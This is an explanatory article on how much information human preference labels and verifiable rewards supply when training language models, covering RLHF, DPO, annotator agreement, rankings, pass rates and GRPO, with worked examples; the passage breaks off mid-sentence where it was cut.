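# How much information human feedback gives an AI model: preference labels compared with reward functions

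## Preference labels, reward functions and what "information" means

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further on feedback about its own answers, so that good answers become more likely. One main form of feedback is the preference label, which records a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The other is the reward function, usually a computer program, which gives a score to any answer without asking a person. Examples include a program that runs generated code against a set of tests and a script that compares the last line of a solution with the known answer to a maths problem.

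How much a model can learn from one human judgement or one score depends on how each training method works and on what "information" means. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### Training on a given reward function

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. The developer draws a prompt. The policy writes a complete response, from the first word to the final answer, and one such attempt is an episode. The reward function returns a score $r(x,y)$. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less, and the loop starts again. Over many rounds it looks for the policy with the highest average score:

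$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{x} \rho(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the probability of drawing the prompt $x$. The formulas below write an average of this kind as $\mathbb{E}$. In general, reinforcement learning also covers agents whose actions change the situations they meet later. Many methods for language models instead treat each prompt as a separate problem and the whole response as a single action, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

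A score from an automatic check is a verifiable reward, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Liu and colleagues give DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as prominent examples of the approach.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) addressed this kind of problem by dropping the assumption that the environment supplies a reward. Instead, a human overseer compared pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent aimed to behave as the human preferred while requesting as few comparisons as possible.

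Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline, which runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers. The result is the starting model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Let the starting model write two answers to each prompt, and ask a person which is better. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.
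3. Fit a reward model to these labels. This is a network that predicts a score for any response.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Step 3 needs an assumption that connects people's choices to scores. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, the reward gap:

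$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%.

For example, a prompt might have four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with hidden scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Neither the labeller nor the developer ever sees these scores, but under the Bradley-Terry model the scores determine how often the labeller prefers one answer to another.

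| Comparison | Reward gap | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C, C with D | 1 | 73% |
| A with C, B with D | 2 | 88% |
| A with D | 3 | 95% |

Even when A is clearly better than B, people still label B as better about one time in four. In the model, this counts as ordinary noise in human choice.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores $r_\phi$ that make the collected labels as probable as possible, where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the network. The training loss is

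$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

and it falls as the network puts the preferred answer further above the other. In practice developers often take the fine-tuned language model itself and add a layer that outputs a single number. If only that last layer learns, Liu and colleagues point out, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

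Step 4 then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

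Suppose the starting model gives A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each, and the reward model has recovered the hidden scores exactly. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With $\beta = 4$, it stays closer to the starting model and gives them 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%. Both cases use the same labels and the same reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels and aims at the same objective, without a separate reward model and without a reinforcement learning loop. It rests on the fact that the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution that one can write down. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, goes through the algebra line by line. In shortened form, for one prompt and any reward $r$, maximising the objective is the same as minimising

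$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, only the KL term matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when its two arguments are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$: the starting model, with each response's probability multiplied up or down according to its score. The percentages for A to D above come from this formula.

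As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward through the policy. Write $\ell_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far a policy $\pi$ has raised or lowered its probability compared with the starting model. Then

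$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Both responses share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a preference probability that contains nothing but the policy and the starting model, and fitting it to the labels gives the DPO loss, in which $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its trainable weights $\theta$:

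$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the same reward-model loss, with $\beta\, \ell_{\pi_\theta}$ in place of the score. Lambert remarks that people often think DPO trains a policy without a reward model, when it fits one implicitly.

In the running example, at $\beta = 1$, the best policy raises A from 25% to 64%, a log-ratio of 0.95, and lowers B from 25% to 24%, a log-ratio of −0.05. The difference is 1, the same as the reward gap between A and B. Each log-ratio is 1.05 below the corresponding reward, which is 2 for A and 1 for B. That shift is $\log Z(x)$, and comparisons between answers to this prompt cannot reveal it because it affects all of them equally.

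### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(X=x)\,\log_2 P(X=x)$$

or, in the reading that Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, give, the expected number of bits one needs to identify $X$. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, since anyone who bets on heads is usually right.

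Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after one has seen $Y$. Imagine a drawer with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Somebody takes one at random and tosses it once. The thing to learn is which coin it was, and before the toss that is a full bit of uncertainty. Heads comes up and the odds move to nine to one for the first coin, which leaves 0.47 bits. The toss has supplied 0.53 bits about the coin.

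If one coin instead lands heads 51% of the time and the other 49%, heads and tails are still equally likely to someone who doesn't know which coin is in play, so the toss still has an entropy of 1 bit. But it now gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about which coin was tossed, and the rest of its entropy is noise.

If somebody takes notes using only a record of the toss, the notes cannot contain more information about the coin than the toss did, and they can contain less if parts are illegible. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for any processing, including the training of a neural network.

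### Three quantities that people call "information"

Discussions of feedback often run together three different amounts.

The maximum information a signal can carry depends only on how many values it can take. A preference label without ties and a pass-or-fail reward each have two possible values, so each can carry at most 1 bit. A score with sixteen levels can carry up to 4 bits. Because this maximum doesn't depend on the task or the people giving the feedback, it is a poor guide to how much anyone will learn from the signal.

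The mutual information between a signal and the thing to be learned measures how much the signal reveals about it. Tosses from the two drawers of coins had the same ceiling and the same entropy, but their mutual information differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Human labels behave similarly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a labeller with limited time and attention, and shows that a label can be maximally random while carrying almost no information about the reward gap. For example, a tired annotator who skims two long answers and guesses still produces a label with 1 bit of entropy.

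This second amount is undefined until the target is specified. Four answers can be ordered from best to worst in 24 ways. If all were equally likely beforehand, identifying the right ordering takes 4.6 bits. Six labels, one for each pair, can't supply more than that about the ordering, even though their combined ceiling is 6 bits. If the target is only which answer is best, 2 bits are enough. If it is the exact scores, the number is larger and in principle has no limit. Lu and colleagues treat the choice of target as central to designing a learning agent, because a complicated environment contains far more information than any agent could gather or use. They cite Howard's 1966 observation that losing all one's money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

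The amount of information also depends on what the model has already learned. A label that a partly trained reward model could have predicted with 95% confidence adds less than it would have at the start of training.

The training method extracts the part of this information that ends up in the trained model. By the data-processing inequality, training cannot extract more about the target from a signal than the signal reveals, and it usually extracts less. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with DQN, an agent built to play arcade games from screen images. The images may reveal an enormous amount about the game, but DQN is designed to keep mainly what helps it estimate the value of each possible action. Preference training also discards information. If a labeller marks A as "much better" than D, the loss functions given above use the fact that A won but not by how much. Lambert notes that standard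 DPO gives every pair equal weight, even though developers can collect more than a bare choice.

Knowing one of these amounts doesn't tell us the others. "Only one bit" describes the most a label can hold. Whether a label reveals more about its target than an episode does depends on the reward gap and the labeller for the label, and on how often the policy succeeds for the episode.

### What the information is about

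A preference label gives information about what people want. The survey by Liu and colleagues has an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. A program could not have computed that choice from an existing rule, and the label is evidence about the person's unwritten standard. The evidence is rather weak, since the choice alone does not show whether the correct name, the warning or the length decided it. Annotators also differ in values and expertise, so a developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should represent.

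A verifiable reward applies a standard that somebody has already written down. Running tests on a piece of code gives no new information about what the programmer wanted, because the programmer put that into the tests when writing them. The score shows which attempts meet that standard, which can be hard to find out because the space of possible programs is vast and most of them fail. According to Liu and colleagues, replacing human labels with a checker changes the statistical problem from estimating a hidden reward from noisy choices to exploring a large space in which successes may be rare. They add that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out tone, safety and general helpfulness, and they see the two approaches as complementary.

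A bit from a preference label is therefore as much information as a bit from a checker, but the two are useful for different things. A developer can't learn from a thousand unit test results whether users like comments in their code, or prove with a thousand preference labels that a program runs.

### What counts as one example

| Training route | One example | Source of the feedback | What the feedback is about |
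|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward | An episode: a prompt, one response, its score | A program | Which attempts meet a written criterion |
| RLHF, fitting the reward model | A labelled pair: a prompt, two responses, the choice between them | A person | What people want |
| RLHF, training the policy | An episode, scored by the reward model | The reward model | Which responses the reward model rates highly |
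| DPO | A labelled pair | A person | What people want |

The units differ in the resources they require as well as in content. A labelled pair takes a person's time to read two answers, while an episode takes computing time to generate and score one response. Sixteen attempts at the same maths problem count as sixteen episodes.

RLHF uses both preference labels and reward-scored episodes, so its totals are easy to misread. A developer might collect 50,000 labelled pairs and then run a million episodes against the reward model. Those episodes help the policy find responses that the reward model rates highly. They add no information about what people want beyond what the labels and the pretrained model already contained, because the reward model was built from those two. To learn more about what people want, the developer has to collect more human feedback.

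## How much information one preference label carries

A preference label carries at most 1 bit of information, and usually much less, because the outcome is partly random and partly predictable beforehand.

### The entropy of the label, minus the noise

Write $y$ for the label and $\theta$ for the hidden scores. Before the labeller chooses, the evidence so far leaves many values of $\theta$ open. Each of them implies some probability $p_\theta$ that the first answer wins, and their average, $\bar p$, is the best available prediction of the label. The label then supplies this much information about the scores:

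$$I(\theta; y) = h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta)\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function $h$ gives the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. The first term is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees it. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the scores, which is pure noise.

Mutual information is symmetric, so this equals the drop in uncertainty about the scores. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the formula to choose which questions a learner should ask. The entropy of a two-valued label is easy to compute, while the entropy of a large set of model parameters usually isn't.

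Suppose a learner already knows that two answers are equally good. Then $p_\theta$ is one half for every $\theta$ the learner still considers possible, both terms equal 1 bit, and the difference is zero. The label has a full bit of entropy, but the learner learns nothing about $\theta$ from it.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) ran into this case in *Asking Easy Questions*, which studies robots that learn what a person wants by asking for comparisons. A popular method chooses the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses, and they proved that a question with two identical options is an optimal choice under it. They also give a less extreme example, in which the right speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second and the robot asks whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect reply would halve the possibilities, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

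### Learning which answer is better

In the running example, the scores of A and B differ by 1. A learner who knows the size of this gap but has no idea which answer is better gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so the first term is 1 bit. The labeller picks the better answer only 73.1% of the time, so even someone who knew the scores would have $h(0.731) = 0.84$ bit of uncertainty about the label. The label therefore gives $1 - 0.84 = 0.16$ bit about which answer is better. The same calculation gives 0.47 bit for A and C, whose scores differ by 2, and 0.72 bit for A and D, whose scores differ by 3.

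A label gives much less information about the direction as the gap between the two answers shrinks. For a small gap $d$, it gives roughly $0.18\,d^2$ bits, so halving the gap leaves about a quarter of the information. At a gap of 0.1, that is less than 0.002 bit. This matters for RLHF because both answers in a pair often come from the same model and may be similar in quality.

A label also gives less information when earlier evidence already favors one answer. If the two answers' rewards differ by 3 and the learner is already 95% sure which is better, the next label gives 0.17 bit, compared with 0.72 bit if the learner were only 50% sure.

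Usually the learner doesn't know the gap in advance either. Suppose a learner knows that the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 but not which answer has which, and all 24 assignments are equally likely. For any pair, the gap is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one third and 3 with probability one sixth. On average, noise accounts for 0.64 bit of the first label, which leaves 0.36 bit of information about the ordering. Finding the full ordering takes 4.6 bits. If the developer fixes the pairs in advance, the labels together carry at most the sum of what each would carry alone, so even an ideal learner needs at least 13 labels, about two for each of the six possible pairs. The practical number is higher because noisy labels always leave some doubt.

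### Learning by how much it is better

Suppose the learner already knows that A beats D and wants to know whether the gap is 3 or 6. A labeller prefers D about 4.7% of the time if the gap is 3, and 0.25% of the time if it is 6. A almost always wins in both cases, so one more label for A gives very little information about the size of the gap. If both gaps are equally likely beforehand, the label gives 0.018 bit, about a fortieth of what it gave when the learner didn't know which answer was better. Telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 3 is much easier, at 0.21 bit per label.

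The usual measure for estimating a size is Fisher information. It describes how sharply the data respond to a small change in the quantity of interest, here the reward gap. For a Bradley-Terry comparison it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. With $n$ independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

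| True gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Bits about which is better, if the size is known | Fisher information about the size | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.47 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.72 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.98 | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |

The two information columns move in opposite directions because a larger gap between two answers makes it easier to tell which is better but harder to tell by how much.

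A label between two equally good answers gives no information to a learner who already knows that the gap is zero, which was the earlier case. Fisher information applies to a learner who is still estimating the gap. It is highest in the first row because the win rate changes most with the gap when the gap is near zero, so a modest number of labels can show that the answers are about equally good.

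The last row shows that information about the size of the gap comes from the labeller's mistakes. In 1,600 comparisons at a gap of 6, the worse answer wins about four times, and the estimate depends almost entirely on those four results. With so few, the standard error is itself only a rough guide. If a labeller never made a mistake, even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the order of the answers, not the distance between them.

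A real reward model estimates weights that apply to many prompts and answers at once, instead of one gap at a time. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write out the Fisher information for the last layer of such a model:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^\top$$

Here $\Phi_{i,1}$ and $\Phi_{i,2}$ are the lists of numbers the network uses to represent the two answers in pair $i$. Each label's contribution grows with the difference between the two representations and shrinks as the result becomes more predictable. If the representations are nearly the same, the label gives little information about the weights, however uncertain the result. Shen and colleagues conclude that the most useful pairs have different representations and moderate reward gaps, and they compare a pair that is too easy to a chess match between a world champion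 and a beginner. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses a similar information matrix to study which pairs to send to labellers.

How much the size of a reward gap matters depends on how the rewards will be used. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that reducing uncertainty about all of the reward parameters may be the wrong aim, depending on what the developer needs them for. Picking the best of four answers doesn't require knowing whether the worst answer, D, is 3 or 6 points behind the best, A. RLHF does use the size of that gap. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy produces D about one twentieth as often as A if the gap is 3, and about one four-hundredth as often if it is 6.

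### Turning annotator agreement into bits

Developers can't see the scores of real answers, so they give the same pair of answers to two people and measure how often both choose the same one. With some strong assumptions, they can estimate the information in a label from this rate of agreement.

Assume that one answer in each pair really is better, that every labeller picks it with the same probability $q$, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

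$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

A label is then the true answer sent through a noisy channel that flips it with probability $1-q$. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) also models a person's choice as a signal from a noisy channel. If both answers were equally likely to be better, the label gives $1 - h(q)$ bits.

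The best-known agreement figures for RLHF come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, screened and trained them, and answered their questions as they worked. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, the paper cites 73% agreement between researchers in an earlier summarization project.

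If two labellers agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, and a label carries 0.36 bits. A single label can carry at most 1 bit, so it would take nearly three of these labels to provide that much information.

More recent figures are no higher. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of AI models on professional work, experts who compared pieces of work from their own field agreed 71% of the time, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the noise. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

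| Judgement | Agreement | Implied chance that each person is right | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, labellers without screening | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labellers | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| *GDPval*, professional work | 71% | 82% | 0.33 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasive arguments | 56% | 67% | 0.09 |

A drop in agreement from 73% to 56% thus removes about three quarters of the information. Labels that carry little information can also be expensive. An expert review in *GDPval* took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. If each review produces one comparison, the cost is about $260 per bit.

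### Where the agreement calculation goes wrong

The bits in the table rest on the assumptions about $q$, and real labelling breaks all of them to some degree.

Some pairs are harder than others. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, human agreement averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. How much information a label carries then depends on whether the learner can recognise a hard pair. If labellers choose at random on half of all pairs and agree on 96% of the rest, overall agreement is still 73%. A learner who can tell hard pairs from easy ones gets an average of 0.43 bit per label, all of it from the easy half. A learner who can't has to treat every label as 74% reliable and gets only 0.17 bit about which answer is better.

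It isn't easy to recognise hard pairs automatically. *STATe-of-Thoughts* grouped its pairs by the score gap a language model had estimated. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should agree more often as the gap grows. But they agreed on 58.4% of pairs with small gaps, 51.5% with medium gaps and 58.3% with large gaps, so the estimated gap didn't predict where people would agree.

Labellers can give developers a better indication of how far to trust a label by recording how strong their preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The same formula, applied to one person's two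 sessions, gives 0.38 bit for the strong preferences and 0.13 bit for the slight ones.

People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that 84% of users prefer a short answer, 16% prefer a long one, and everyone chooses the answer they prefer. Two random users will agree 73% of the time, the same rate as if everyone wanted the same thing and erred 16% of the time, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. Each label here records perfectly what one person wants, but it still gives only 0.36 bit about what the majority wants.

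Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from differences in values, because differences between people can't explain why someone disagrees with their own earlier choice. Across all 75 repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again 68.0% of the time. That suggests a good deal of noise within each person, though with so few comparisons the figure could easily be off by five points or more. It also comes from a different task, so we can't use it to work out how much of the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers was noise.

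How much information a preference label carries depends on whose preferences are being measured. OpenAI said that its procedure for training InstructGPT aligned the model with the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, and that this did not guarantee alignment with any broader group. A label can be quite informative about the views of 40 contractors but much less informative about the views of the people who will use the model.

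Shared habits cause a different error, because they raise agreement without adding information about quality. If every labeller picked the longer answer, they would always agree, and the formula would give a full bit per label. But a learner that already accounted for the habit could predict every label by counting words, so the labels would give it no information. Any other learner would mistake length for quality. Real labellers are less extreme, but any shared preference for length, confident wording or neat formatting makes their mistakes coincide, so the calculation overstates how often they are right.

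Therefore, 0.36 bit is a rough estimate of how much information a typical label carries. It could be too high or too low for a given dataset, and a developer can't tell which from the agreement rate.

### Rankings of several answers

Labellers can also rank several answers. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ answers without ties, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, which is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers per prompt to collect comparisons faster. They then split each ranking into all of its pairs, giving six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

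The ranking that produced those 36 pairs can hold at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 independent labels could hold up to 36. The ranking holds less because some results follow from others. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes, and only 362,880 of those are consistent with a ranking.

Pairs taken from the same ranking also share errors. If a labeller misreads one answer and ranks it last, the mistake affects all eight pairs that contain that answer. If eight different people each labelled one of those pairs, one person's misreading would affect only one label.

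*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) analyses the loss under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The labeller chooses the top answer with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, then repeats this with the remaining answers until all are ranked. Pairs from one ranking are independent only if they share no answer, so nine answers yield at most four independent pairs.

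The other pairs still contain some information. Hajek and colleagues derive the Fisher information of a ranking of equally good answers, and it follows from their formula that one ranking of $K$ answers is worth as much as

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent labels spread evenly over the pairs. That is 3.8 labels for four answers and 12.3 for nine. Each of the 36 pairs counts for about 0.086 instead of the 0.25 that a separate label would contribute.

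The running example gives a similar result for answers that differ in quality. If the learner knows the four scores but not which answer has which score, a Plackett-Luce ranking of A, B, C and D provides 1.4 bits about the true order, out of a maximum of 4.6. One label provided 0.36 bit, so the ranking again provides about four times as much information as one label.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model, they first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were separate examples, and the model overfitted after a single pass through the data. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer could take part in eight separate updates of the weights. They then put all pairs from one ranking into a single update and averaged their losses. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably, and training took less computation because the network processed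 each answer only once. Hajek and colleagues' results also support keeping all the pairs. Under their model, a method that treats the pairs as independent but gives those from longer rankings less weight comes close to the best possible accuracy when the answers to rank are assigned at random.

The number of pairs in a dataset can be much larger than the number of independent labels they are worth. The reward-model data for InstructGPT covered about 33,000 training prompts. Four answers to each prompt would give 198,000 pairs, worth about 126,000 independent labels if the answers were close in quality. Nine answers to each would give nearly 1.2 million pairs, worth about 407,000 independent labels.

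## How much information a reward signal carries in reinforcement learning

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per episode, the same maximum as a preference label. The actual amount depends mostly on the pass rate, the probability that the current policy's attempt succeeds.

### The entropy of the pass rate

When the policy passes with probability $p$, the entropy of the reward is $h(p)$, the same function as for a preference label. It is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. A program normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its reward, unlike a human label, has no noise to subtract. All of the reward's entropy can therefore be information about which responses pass.

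Suppose that A is the only correct answer in the running example, that the learner doesn't know this, and that the policy writes each of the four answers 25% of the time. A pass identifies the correct answer and supplies 2 bits, while a failure rules out one answer and supplies 0.42 bit. Since 25% of attempts pass, an attempt supplies 0.81 bit on average, which is $h(0.25)$.

An average pass rate can make rewards look more informative than they are. If a policy always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest, the average pass rate is 50%, so the formula gives 1 bit per episode. But after one attempt at a problem, the learner can predict the result of every later attempt, so 32 attempts at that problem supply 1 bit instead of 32. Real problems are less extreme, but *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor et al., 2026) points out that attempts at the same problem are correlated,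 so they carry less information than the same number of attempts at different problems.

The amount of information a reward carries also depends on what the policy can already derive. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a perfect mathematician would learn nothing from hearing that an attempt was right. The reward can still inform the policy because the policy can't yet derive the answer reliably.

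### A reward compared with the right answer

Supervised training, which includes the initial stage of predicting text, shows the model the right answer instead of scoring its guess. If the model gave that answer a probability of $p$, the answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information.

| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the right answer | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
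|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 57% |

The top row describes a model that picks one token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the right token supplies 16.6 bits. A pass also supplies 16.6 bits, because it identifies the right token, but the chance of a pass is only 1 in 100,000. Each failure rules out a single token and supplies about 0.000014 bit. On average, the reward supplies about 1/90,000 as much information as seeing the right token.

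On average, the right answer supplies at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who knows the right answer can score the attempt. The reward seems to supply more in the bottom row because the reward column averages over passes and failures, while the other column covers only the case in which the answer the model favours at 90% is correct. If the model's confidence is accurate, that answer is wrong one time in ten, and seeing the right one then supplies at least 3.3 bits. Averaged over both cases, the right answer supplies at least 0.47 bit, which is no less than the reward supplies.

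To go from 1 success in 100,000 to 1 in 10, a model has to improve tenfold four times, and the reward carries less than half a bit per episode throughout. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that already succeeds some of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) includes a direct test with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. One version produced the target behaviour 8.0% of the time before reinforcement learning and more than 90% of the time afterwards. Versions that started at 0.3% and 0.0% did not learn it.

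### What the algorithm takes from the rewards

Many of the experiments on this subject use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each reward $R_j$ with the others in the group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result $A_j$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If all the responses pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. At a pass rate of 10%, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. A group where all eight fail still carries some information, since those responses are now known to be wrong, but GRPO doesn't use it.

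Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that when Qwen3-14B trained on software engineering tasks, only about 26 of the 64 groups in each training step contained both passing and failing attempts. Groups with one pass in eight attempts are also less useful than balanced ones, because they allow 7 comparisons between a pass and a failure, while groups with four passes allow 16.

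Zhu and colleagues therefore moved difficult and easy tasks closer to a 50% pass rate. When the model mostly failed a task, they started new attempts partway through an earlier success. When it mostly passed, they started partway through an earlier failure. The model trained only on the newly written part. Qwen3-14B reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and Qwen3-32B in 173 instead of 268. The scores average several evaluations of one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the speed-up. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that 50% is the best difficulty for learning overall. Entropy measures how unpredictable the result is, and a useless task can be as unpredictable as a useful one.

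Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from September 2025, gives a more general argument for the limit. It applies to policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In simplified form, the update to the model after one episode is

$$G = A \cdot S, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the response $y$ more probable, and the advantage $A$ sets how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. The direction depends only on the model and the response it has just written. The reward function $r$ affects the update only through $A$, so by the data-processing inequality

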